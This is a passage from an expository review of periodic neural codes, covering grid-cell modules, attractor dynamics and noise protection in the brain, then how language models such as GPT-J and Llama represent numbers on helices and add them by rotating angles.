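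Even without added unevenness, the network holds the stored value only at certain positions. Because the frequencies are random, the overlaps between patterns vary a little around their expected values, which makes some positions slightly more stable than their neighbours. A stored position slides to the nearest of these and stays there. Raising the frequency brings the stable positions closer together on the track, but it does not bring the corresponding patterns of neural activity closer together.

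Cotteret and colleagues tested this with 4,096 neurons. They added random errors to the weights that were, on average, as large as the weights themselves. At every time step, they also set a random 10 percent of the neurons to 0 or 1 at random. About half of these were already in the state they received, so about 5 percent of all neurons changed. This is a lot of noise for blocks of eight, where only 512 neurons should be active and about 180 silent ones switch on by mistake.

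At a mean frequency of 16 per metre, the stored position drifted noticeably and then stopped. At 64 per metre it drifted much less, and the random walk did not return. Across the frequencies they tested, the typical drift fell as ω to the power −0.85, so doubling the frequency cut it by about 45 percent. A longer path alone should have halved the drift. They attribute the shortfall to interference, because the same connections have to store more distinct states. They conclude that the network can hold a position on a one-metre track to within a millimetre.

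The comparison across frequencies is the best evidence because only the code changes. The comparison with the two older models is less controlled, since they have different neurons and dynamics, and Cotteret and colleagues had to apply the noise to them differently to make it roughly equivalent. The interference suggests that the power law can't continue indefinitely. At some frequency, the weights should no longer be able to separate the patterns for distant positions, and the errors would then be large jumps.

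The title's claim that high resolution "requires" a grid-like code is stronger than the argument supports, because neurons with many irregularly placed active stretches could also give a suitable path. The model also has 512 separate frequencies, from 4,096 neurons in blocks of eight, whereas a rat probably has fewer than ten grid modules. The model can correct many faulty blocks at once because hundreds of others outweigh them, but a code with only a few modules has much less redundancy.

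A memory for position also has to be updated as the animal moves. Cotteret and colleagues do this with a second set of weights, which has almost no effect until an outside signal silences about half of the blocks. The active pattern then shifts a little way along the path at each step, and silencing the other half reverses the direction. They used the same method to store planes, spheres and a Möbius strip. For two-dimensional space, they argue that grid cells separate nearby positions better than neurons that respond in stripes, because a grid cell's activity changes whichever way the animal walks. A stripe neuron's activity stays the same when the animal walks along a stripe.

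### Do grid modules behave as attractors?

In 2009, *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* still described proof of continuous attractors in the brain as elusive, and proposed grid cells as a good place to look for it. Attractor models predict that two cells in the same module keep a fixed offset between their firing fields, because the connections between the cells allow no other pattern. If the fields are half a period apart in one room, they should be half a period apart in every room.

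Much of the evidence since then, summarized in *Velocity coupling of grid cell modules enables stable embedding* (Mosheiff and Burak, 2019), supports this. Yoon and colleagues reported in 2013 that cells within a module keep strict relations in their joint activity, even when experimenters abruptly distort a familiar enclosure or move the animal to a new one. Other groups found that these relations persist when the hippocampus is inactive, when a genetic change disrupts the cells' regular firing fields, and during sleep. The sleep result is especially strong evidence because a sleeping animal receives no sensory information about its position that could keep the cells coordinated.

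In two dimensions, a module has two phases, one for each direction of the grid, and both wrap around. Its possible states should therefore form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) reports this shape in recordings. *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* (2024) adds data from 747 grid cells in 35 modules of four animals. The cells' maps changed between blocks of trials, but the correlations between cells did not, as if the bump were following a new path on the same torus.

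The exact wiring is less certain. Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024), in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, object that a full two-dimensional attractor is complex to build and too rigid, because experiments have produced deviations from the hexagonal pattern that it wouldn't allow. The evidence that some recurrent circuit holds each module together is still strong, but it concerns each module separately. Finding a torus in every module doesn't show that anything links the modules to one another, and the noise protection depends on such a link.

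### Keeping the modules in step

If each module is a separate attractor, its phase diffuses independently of the others. Suppose a decoder can tolerate phase errors of 5 percent of a period, and the typical error reaches 1 percent after one second. It then reaches 5 percent after 25 seconds. From about that point, the phases often match some distant position better than the true one, and the decoder makes the large jumps of the threshold effect. Spare capacity can delay this, but the variance keeps growing, so an uncorrected periodic code will eventually fail.

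Mosheiff and Burak compare two modules to a pair of meshing gears of different sizes that roll together. The two angles identify a position over a long distance, as long as neither gear slips. Fixing the gears rigidly together would prevent slipping, but both would then always show the same angle, and the pair could represent only the positions within one rotation. Mosheiff and Burak therefore couple the modules' speeds instead of their phases.

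In their model, each module has two rings of neurons, one that pushes the bump left and one that pushes it right. The difference in activity between the rings is a good estimate of how fast the bump is moving. Each module sends this estimate to the others as if it were a signal about the animal's own movement, so when noise pushes one bump, the others move along with it. A bump in a module with a longer period shifts through a smaller angle, just as the larger of two meshing gears does. Each module also inhibits its own motion signal, because the mutual excitation would otherwise make the network unstable.

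In 100 simulations, three modules followed a rat's recorded path for 20 seconds, with independent noise in each module's movement signal. The decoded position jumped at least once in almost every run without coupling, but never when the modules were coupled. Coupling also made the ordinary error grow only a third as fast, because the three modules averaged their noise. When the noise came from irregular firing inside the modules, some jumps occurred even with coupling, but far fewer than without it.

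This coupling cannot remove drift that all the modules share. It also can't repair an existing mismatch, because it responds only to speeds and favors no combination of phases. Cotteret and colleagues' network differs mainly in that it can repair mismatches, because its weights store the combinations that belong to real positions and pull the state back to them. But that network has to learn the track first, whereas speed coupling works immediately in a place the animal has never visited. Connections from grid cells to place cells and back could also repair mismatches, but Mosheiff and Burak doubt that the right ones could form immediately in a new environment.

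Some experimental evidence supports coupling. *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated from external sensory cues* (2022) found that modules stay in step even without guidance from the senses, as one would expect if connections inside the brain link them. This doesn't by itself show whether those connections carry information about speed, as Mosheiff and Burak propose, or run through the hippocampus.

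### What the code contributes and what the dynamics contribute

The simulations separate the effect of the code from that of the recurrent dynamics. Cotteret and colleagues changed the frequencies and kept the dynamics the same, so the smaller drift at high frequency comes from the code. Mosheiff and Burak switched the coupling on and off without changing the code, so the jumps disappear because of the dynamics.

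Burak and Fiete's formula for a single ring shows that the code determines how much error a given disturbance causes. If the neurons' inputs change k times as fast with the stored value, every gᵢ′ grows by a factor of k. The numerator then grows by a factor of k² and the denominator by k⁴, so D falls by a factor of k² and the typical error by k. Doubling the frequency therefore halves the error, and achieving the same reduction without changing the frequency would take four times as many neurons. The gain comes purely from the geometry of the path, so any system that reads such a code can benefit, as long as other periods identify which turn of the ring the value is on.

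The recurrent dynamics determine how much of the disturbance survives. At each step, they remove the part of the noise that pushes the state off the path, before it can build up. In Cotteret and colleagues' network, they also hold the value at a stable point so that it doesn't drift along the path. A network without such feedback is protected only by the code, and this would be true of transformers if they have no comparable dynamics.

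Koyluoglu and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory*, asked how much difference the code could make if the storage networks stayed the same. They treat the networks as noisy channels, with an encoder before them and a decoder after them. If the brain stores each of K items directly in its own share of the neurons, the squared error should grow in proportion to both K and the delay. With the best possible code, spread over M networks, the lowest achievable squared error is instead roughly

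(1 + S)^(−M/K),

where S is the signal-to-noise ratio of each network and falls as the delay grows. Adding networks reduces this error exponentially.

Koyluoglu and colleagues compared both predictions with data from ten people who memorized the orientations of up to six coloured bars. Direct storage fitted poorly because the error rose much more steeply with the number of bars than the theory allowed. The formula for the best code fitted well and needed about a fortieth of the neural resources. The comparison doesn't show which code people use, or even whether it is periodic. The researchers say the grid code is the only known neural code for a continuous quantity that can achieve exponential gains, but they think others could if different groups of neurons held independent parts of the value. Their estimate of the saving leaves out the neurons needed for encoding and decoding, which could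 offset much of it.

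## Is noise protection the reason that grid cells are periodic?

Noise protection alone does not explain why grid cells are periodic. When theorists look for the code that represents position most accurately with a limited number of neurons, they usually find place cells or cells with several scattered firing fields. Regular modules like those in the brain appear when the code must also be easy to update as the animal moves. Noise does help explain why there are several modules instead of one.

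### Codes that only have to represent position

Theorists study why the brain uses a particular code by choosing an objective, such as telling positions apart with low firing rates, and computing which code achieves it best. Dorrell and Whittington review over a decade of this work on grid cells. They find that the main difference between the theories is whether the objective includes path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

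Sengupta and colleagues (2018) left out path integration and looked for a code with no negative firing rates that gives nearby positions similar activity and distant positions different activity. They proved that, with unlimited neurons, the best such code consists of place cells.

Some objectives of this kind do produce hexagonal grids. Dordek and colleagues (2016) obtained them by extracting the main patterns of variation from simulated place cells, using only positive weights. However, they simulated each place field with a ring of suppressed activity around it, and a plain bump fits recorded place cells better. The grids also fell into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, whereas all cells in a real module share one orientation. Pettersen and colleagues (2024) used an objective that preserves short distances and found similar misalignment, which disappeared when they added path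 integration.

Shared alignment is a handicap for a code that only has to identify positions, because no cell in the module can distinguish two positions exactly one period apart. Rotating or rescaling each cell's lattice separately would usually improve the code. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that when neurons are scarce, the most efficient code has cells with several fields at random positions. This agrees with the geometry of noise protection, which doesn't require a periodic path.

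### Shifting the code with one matrix

When an animal steps north, its brain has to replace the activity pattern for the old position with the pattern for the new one. This is easy with place cells, because the active cell and the step determine which cell comes next. If cells have scattered fields, one active cell and the step are not enough to determine the next cell, so the circuit has to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells. In a grid module, every field of a cell has the same neighbours, so the active cell and the step again determine the next cell, wherever the animal is.

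Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, express this requirement in algebra. Let g(x) be the list of firing rates at position x. For each step Δx, there must be one matrix W(Δx) that carries out the step from every starting point:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for all x.

A Fourier feature meets this condition. For a period T, write θ = 2πx/T for the phase and δ = 2πΔx/T for the change in phase. Then

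cos(θ + δ) = cos δ · cos θ − sin δ · sin θ,
sin(θ + δ) = sin δ · cos θ + cos δ · sin θ.

The multipliers cos δ and sin δ depend on the step but not on the position, so they form a single rotation matrix. For example, with a period of 10, adding 5 rotates the pair for 47, (−0.31, −0.95), by 180 degrees to (0.31, 0.95), which is the pair for 52. The same matrix takes the pair for 3 to the pair for 8. If the code has several periods, W(Δx) contains one such rotation for each.

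The converse is less obvious: a bounded code that meets the condition must consist of Fourier features and a constant. Two steps in a row must have the same effect as one step of their combined length, so W(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = W(Δ₂)W(Δ₁). If W changes smoothly with the step, this forces it to have the form exp(AΔx) for some fixed matrix A, and therefore g(x) = exp(Ax)g(0). The entries of such an expression can only combine constants, powers of x, exponentials and sine waves. Powers and exponentials grow without limit in at least one direction, which firing rates can't do. That leaves

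g(x) = a₀ + Σ_d [a_d sin(ω_d x) + b_d cos(ω_d x)],

where a₀, a_d and b_d are fixed vectors and each ω_d is a frequency. Every frequency takes up two dimensions, so N neurons can hold fewer than N/2 of them. Dorrell and colleagues derive the same formula by treating the line as part of a very large circle and applying a theorem about groups of matrices.

This derivation does not rule out place cells. If each number from 0 to 99 has its own unit on a ring, a matrix that shifts all activity five units along adds 5 to any number, wrapping round at 100. The activity pattern with a single active unit is a sum of all the sine waves that fit the ring, so the limit on frequencies matters only when there are fewer neurons than positions. Dorrell and Whittington find that place cells are the best code when neurons are plentiful, with or without path integration.

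The derivation also excludes straight lines only because firing rates are bounded. The code (x, 1) meets the condition, since the matrix with rows (1, Δx) and (0, 1) maps it to (x + Δx, 1). Dorrell and colleagues rule out the two-dimensional version of this code because it would need negative or unlimited firing rates. But over a short range such as 0 to 99, the values on a line stay moderate, so ease of shifting doesn't by itself favour a circle over a line. A helix with a constant coordinate added also meets the condition.

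Experiments support the idea that the brain uses grid cells for path integration. Gil and colleagues (2018) removed one type of receptor from a region of the mouse brain that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. Vollan and colleagues (2025) estimated the connections between neurons from the timing of their spikes and found the shifted pattern that moves the bump of activity in attractor models.

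The theory fits the data less well in three dimensions, where it predicts regular lattices but recordings from bats and rats show irregular fields. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that the animals' three-dimensional navigation is suboptimal. When they drop the matrix requirement from their two-dimensional simulations, they also get scattered fields, so the brain may not meet that requirement in three dimensions.

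### Why there are several modules

Path integration explains why the cells in a module are aligned, but not why there are several modules. Dorrell and Whittington attribute the number of modules to the way the objective rewards separation between activity patterns.

The simplest objective maximizes the average squared distance between the patterns for different positions. This mostly rewards moving apart patterns that are already easy to distinguish. Increasing a distance from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the squared distance, while increasing it from 3 to 4 adds 7. Dorrell and Whittington call objectives like this "functionally linear", and include those that reconstruct place cells with a linear decoder. Their alternative penalizes each pair of positions by

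exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is roughly the distance at which two patterns become distinguishable. Increasing a distance from 1σ to 2σ cuts this penalty from 0.61 to 0.14, but increasing it from 3σ to 4σ cuts it by only about 0.01. The code therefore gains most by separating the patterns that are easiest to confuse. The full objective also gives more weight to places the animal visits often and less to pairs of positions that are very close together.

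The best code depends on both the objective and path integration when neurons are scarce:

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered fields | Several aligned grid modules |

Dorrell and colleagues explain why there are several modules as a compromise between what suits single neurons and what suits the population. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, but a sine wave is below zero half the time. Adding a constant fixes this but uses up firing that could have carried information about position. Adding waves at multiples of the same frequency raises the low points, so a smaller constant is enough. Single neurons therefore do best with frequencies in simple ratios such as 2 to 1.

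The population does best when its periods are not in simple ratios, because simple ratios make the code repeat too soon. Vágó and Ujfalussy found this with two periods in the ratio 3 to 2. Grouping neurons into modules allows simple ratios where they are needed, within each module, and avoids them between modules. In a simulation with 64 neurons, every neuron ended up in one of three modules.

The linear objective removes the population's side of this compromise, because the average squared distance depends only on the total strength of the waves, not on how their frequencies are related. A second module therefore brings no benefit. Dorrell and Whittington also explain the result in terms of decoding. A code with several modules identifies a position by a combination of active cells, each of which is also active at many other positions. A weighted sum of the cells' activity can't respond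 to the combination alone. The sinusoidal probe, for example, needs the nonlinear step of choosing the highest score to tell 47 from 37.

Dorrell and colleagues note that σ can stand for a noise level, so the objective that gives several modules rewards patterns that noise is unlikely to confuse. Several modules are useful only when the noise is weak enough for the network to use the extra resolution. When σ is large compared with the differences in firing, the penalty is approximately 1 − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²/2σ², which is the linear objective again, so one module is best. The evidence for this account is narrow, since Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that derive several aligned modules as the best solution, and both use this penalty.

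Modules can also form without any coding objective. Kang and Balasubramanian (2019), in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, simulated a chain of 12 attractor networks in which the reach of inhibition increased smoothly from one end to the other. The grid spacing also increased smoothly along the chain. When they added excitatory connections between neighbouring networks, the spacing increased in jumps instead, forming three modules, with the spacing growing by a factor of about 1.7 from one module to the next.

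This shows how modules could develop but not whether evolution kept them because they resist noise. Module orientations offer a way to compare the two accounts. In Kang and Balasubramanian's standard simulations, successive modules differ in orientation by about 30 degrees, which Dorrell and colleagues calculate to be a particularly bad angle for coding. They calculate that the best angle is around 4 degrees, and recordings show small offsets. This modestly favours the coding account, because Dorrell and colleagues' comparison with data is rudimentary and the attractor model produces other angles under other settings.

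### Grid cells in trained networks

Another approach is to train a neural network to path-integrate and see whether grid cells appear. If they appear reliably, the task may require them. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to convert movements into x and y coordinates and found units with repeating fields, although many of the lattices were square. In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal grids in a larger navigation system. But Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that that system's units scored no higher on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise.

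Sorscher and colleagues trained networks whose output had to match the activity of simulated place cells. The lattice depended on the shape of the target fields and on whether the network's internal units could have negative activity:

| Target place fields | Negative activity allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, without a suppressed surround | Yes | Square grids |
| With a suppressed surround | Yes | Irregular patterns |
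| With a suppressed surround | No | Hexagonal grids |

Their explanation extends their 2019 paper, *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. Targets with a suppressed surround vary most strongly at one spatial frequency, and requiring activity to be non-negative favours combining three waves of that frequency into a hexagonal pattern. The results were the same in three kinds of network, one of which doesn't path-integrate, so the hexagons must come mainly from the targets and the non-negativity requirement.

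Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated 2.2 m × 2.2 m arena. Most estimated position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid cells, even though a network needed only one sufficiently grid-like unit to count as having them. Grid cells did not emerge when the networks were trained to output position as x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps.

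Grids emerged reliably with only one form of suppressed surround. The earlier papers described a different form, which rarely worked. In a search of 1,086 runs with settings that are suitable according to the theory, only one run matched the reliable form, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed did not. The width of the target fields also set the grid period, and almost every network had a single module. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells several fields of varied widths, as real place cells have, the networks remained accurate but the grids disappeared.

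According to Schaeffer's summary of the exchange, Sorscher and several co-authors then defended the link between path integration and grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), they concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

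Dorrell and Whittington think sensitivity to settings is not a fatal problem, since the brain could use the settings that work. The suppressed surround is more serious because real place cells don't appear to have it. Dorrell and Whittington also cite studies in which trained networks path-integrate using cells that respond in stripes, and can do so without their grid cells. A grid in a trained network may therefore have little to do with how the network performs its task.

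This is consistent with the derivation with W(Δx), which assumes a separate matrix for each movement. A standard recurrent network keeps its weights fixed, adds the movement as an input and applies a nonlinear function, so it can update its position estimate in other ways. The training results show that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells, though it may still contribute.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the missing conditions include coding quality. They propose that grid cells need nonnegative activity, a path-integrating code that works the same way everywhere, exponential capacity, built-in error correction and information spread evenly across cells. In later work that Dorrell and Whittington describe, Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks that use a matrix for each movement, limit activity, preserve short distances and separate the patterns for different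 positions. The networks developed several aligned modules. Both sides of the dispute therefore reached similar conditions, which combine path integration with a code that keeps positions distinguishable.

### Noise resistance or ease of shifting?

Finding a particular code does not reveal why a network learned it, because different objectives can have the same best solution. For example, recordings show that the activity of a grid module lies on a torus. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that either path integration or a requirement that the code preserve distances in space would produce this shape. Both arguments rely on the assumptions that activity is bounded and that the code has no edges, and neither explains the hexagonal pattern. In the paper's simulations, hexagons appeared only when the torus was of intermediate size.

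A periodic code in any learned network likewise has at least two possible explanations, and both can be true of the same code. The code may protect a value from noise, or it may make the value easy to shift, because one linear map can add the same amount to any starting value. The second explanation is plausible for language models, which have to add numbers and may do so by rotating points around circles.

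The two explanations predict different properties of the code. Error correction across periods needs spare capacity, but not sine waves or regular spacing. For values to be easy to shift, the same map must work from every starting value, but the code needs neither spare capacity nor more than one period. Error correction is of little use in a network with very little noise, and ease of shifting doesn't help a network that stores a value only to read it out later.

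## How do language models encode numbers?

Language models encode a whole number on several circles with different periods, plus a roughly straight component that grows with the value, together forming a helix. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the code follows the decimal system. Models use this code to add. When researchers replaced a number's activation with a point on a fitted helix, most of the activation's effect on the answer remained. Other researchers describe number activations as separate digits or as a value on a line, and these descriptions are largely compatible with the helix.

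### From modular addition to ordinary addition

The first detailed account of addition by rotation came from a network far smaller than a language model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network saw 30 percent of the possible pairs in training and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. Its embeddings turned each number into cosine and sine pairs at a few frequencies. The network combined the pairs for a and b into the pairs for a + b, and then scored each candidate answer c by a weighted version of

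Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others improved it slightly.

Every term in the sum equals 1 at the right answer. Because 113 is prime, a single frequency would separate all 113 candidates, but some only by a small margin. At k = 14, for example, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same candidate scores only 1.4 out of 5.

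Circles suit tasks that wrap round. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, but Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found similar waves there too, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They gave GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7 percent accuracy. They then analysed how each layer contributed to the logits, the scores that a model gives to the possible next tokens, using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods. They found strong waves with short periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

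A transformer layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from one token's residual stream to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. Zhou and colleagues filtered either the long waves or the short ones out of each part, with the dividing line just above a period of 10, and measured the accuracy that was left:

| Filtered part | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
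|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. The long waves therefore determine the answer's approximate size, and the short waves determine the exact number, much as successive periods do in a nested code.

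The model already had these waves before the addition training. Zhou and colleagues found them in the number embeddings of many pretrained models, but not in a GPT-2-XL that they trained from random weights only on addition. A smaller GPT-2 trained that way reached 54 percent accuracy, but it reached 100 percent in all five runs when its embeddings were fixed to the pretrained ones. Addition training can produce Fourier features in other settings, though. In later experiments by Fu and colleagues, whether it did depended on how the model split numbers into tokens.

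### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B without further training. They gave each model all 10,000 problems a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent. They focused most of their detailed analysis on GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler.

They began with GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer, for the numbers 0 to 360. The Fourier transform had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Position along the top direction rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. To capture both the waves and the line, they modelled the activation for a as a generalized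 helix:

h(a) = C·B(a),
B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)],

where B(a) lists the helix's nine functions and each column of C is the direction in the residual stream for one of them.

The choice of periods is less certain than the formula suggests. The spectrum has a peak at period 2 when it is computed over 360 numbers, but not over 361. Kantamneni and Tegmark distrusted the spectrum at long periods, and chose a period of 100 partly because its peak was large and partly because people count in tens.

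To find C, they compressed the activations to 100 dimensions with PCA, used linear regression to predict those dimensions from the nine functions, and mapped the result back to the full residual stream. They then used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, which a good fit alone would not show. They ran the model on a problem a + b and stored the activation on the token a. Next, they ran it on a different problem, a′ + b, replaced the activation on a′ with the stored one, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. If patching in a point on the fitted helix raises the logit almost as much as patching in the stored activation, the helix must contain most of the information that the model uses.

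These are GPT-J's results at the best layer for each fit, averaged over 100 pairs of problems:

| What replaced the activation for a′ | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actual activation for a | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the straight component | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine PCA directions | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The comparison with PCA is the most informative. No other nine directions capture more of the variation in the activations than PCA's, yet the helix preserves more of what matters for the sum. The polynomial, which can only describe smooth, non-repeating change, does badly despite having as many adjustable terms as the helix. The helix's straight component adds little to its circles.

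Several controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation. The helix still beat PCA when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80 percent of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Deleting the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a circle of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3. When they projected the numbers that do onto it, those numbers landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

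### Adding 47 and 38 on the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using a procedure that Nanda and colleagues found and other researchers later named the Clock. It represents each number as an angle on every circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

For 47 + 38 with period 10, the angles are 252 and 288 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the angle for numbers ending in 5. A network has only the cosines and sines of the angles, so it would have to use the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, the same ones that shift a Fourier feature by a fixed step. The (cosine, sine) pair is (−0.31, −0.95) for 47 and (0.31, −0.95) for 38. The new cosine is (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) = −1.00 and the new sine is (−0.95)(0.31) + (−0.31)(−0.95) = 0, which gives the point at 180 degrees.

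With period 100, the angles are 169.2 and 136.8 degrees. They add up to 306 degrees, which is the angle for 85. The same steps work on the other two circles:

| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 85 or 185 |

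The Clock never carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The angle on the period-100 circle depends on the whole of 47, including the 7, so the sum already includes the extra ten. Sums in this experiment go up to 198, but 85 and 185 have the same angle on every circle. The straight component can distinguish them, because the lengths 47 and 38 add up to 85.

To read out the answer, the model has to turn the angles into logits. Suppose it scores each candidate c by adding up cos(2π(85 − c)/T) over the four periods. The score for 85 is 4. The score for 84 and 86 is 1.1, because their angles on the short circles differ from those of 85, but the score for 75 and 95 is 3.8. The most likely mistakes are therefore off by ten, and GPT-J's errors follow this pattern. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent are ten too small and 27.9 percent are ten too large. Ten is also the most common dominant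 period in its logits. The logits are slightly higher for small numbers, which explains why GPT-J's answers are more often too low than too high.

When GPT-J adds two numbers a and b, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b there, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark established these roles by patching one component at a time. Of the model's 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84 percent of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of its 28 MLPs account for 95 percent of the MLPs' effect. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix for a + b describes the last token better than 27 PCA directions do.

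Individual neurons in GPT-J also show periodic structure. The model can solve 80 percent of the addition problems with about 1 percent of its MLP neurons when the rest are held at their average activity. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs with fitted waves of those periods plus a linear term, the neurons kept roughly 75 percent of their performance.

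### What the Clock leaves unexplained

The largest gap in this account is how GPT-J combines the helices for a and b. The identities require the network to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where or how GPT-J does this. They observed only that the helices for a and b enter the MLPs and the helix for a + b comes out. Other procedures could produce the same result, such as the Pizza algorithm, which some one-layer networks trained on modular addition use to compute the angle of the sum.

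The account also fits Llama 3.1-8B less well. The helix describes the model's input numbers, but the helix for a + b explains less of what happens on the last token than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses additional methods, perhaps because its MLPs are gated. Each neuron in a gated MLP passes one weighted sum of its input through a nonlinear function, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. In principle this suits the Clock, since the identities require multiplication.

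In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) have since located much of the combining step in this model. They found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2 percent of its neurons, that form separate clusters. Each cluster computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Llama uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

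To test this, Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60 percent of cases, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, such as 14 or 114. The extra 100 would make sense if the transplanted code has no period longer than 100, because both numbers would then have the same position on every circle. They could also change the answer by setting the angles to those of another sum, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. This suggests that Llama's activations also contain other information about the sum.

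In GPT-J, the helix describes the activations less completely on tasks other than addition. It still beats PCA when the model subtracts 23 from a number, with a logit rise of 7.05 against 6.16. But PCA beats the helix when the model multiplies by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16), divides by 5 and drops the remainder (5.24 against 4.55), or solves x − a = 0 (4.77 against 4.56). The activations must contain something useful for these tasks that the nine functions leave out. Models that split numbers into separate digits, such as Gemma 2, would have to combine the digits before they could use a helix for the whole number.

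### The same waves across models and layers

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether different models learn the same code by comparing the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, all of which have a token for every number from 0 to 999. For each model, they applied PCA and a Fourier transform and ranked the frequencies by strength. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models.

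They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little. The agreement is still striking, because a thousand numbers allow several hundred frequencies and the models are very unlikely to share the same 63 by chance. Their embeddings of other shared tokens agreed much less. A second comparison, of which tokens each model places close together, also showed more agreement for numbers than for other tokens, although some Phi models matched the rest less well. A few of the 63 frequencies account for much of the total strength, so a model that has all of them doesn't necessarily rely on them all.

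The code also persists through the layers. Štefánik and colleagues trained sinusoidal probes on six models, using text such as recipes, medical codes and maths problems, and these probes recovered numbers more accurately than other kinds. A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B worked well on the other middle layers. In all six models, probes trained on every layer except one middle layer were close to 100 percent accurate on that layer. The first and last layers were exceptions because they spread the number over many more directions. Some of this consistency is automatic, since the residual stream carries the embedding forward. The output of the attention heads mostly lacked the sinusoidal pattern.

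Numbers above 999 take several tokens. From the last token of such a number, a probe could also recover the previous three-digit piece with 99 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly for earlier pieces and was near zero for the fifth piece back.

Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether cleaner sinusoids lead to fewer arithmetic errors. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict the correct result of a multiplication or division from the model's activations. They then constructed an artificial vector e for each value from 0 to 999, which the probe would read as that value with as much confidence as possible. Whenever the model was about to give a wrong answer, they replaced its activation h with the mixture

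α·h + (1 − α)·e,

using the vector e for the correct answer. In three models, this corrected up to 30 percent of multiplication errors and up to 42 percent of division errors.

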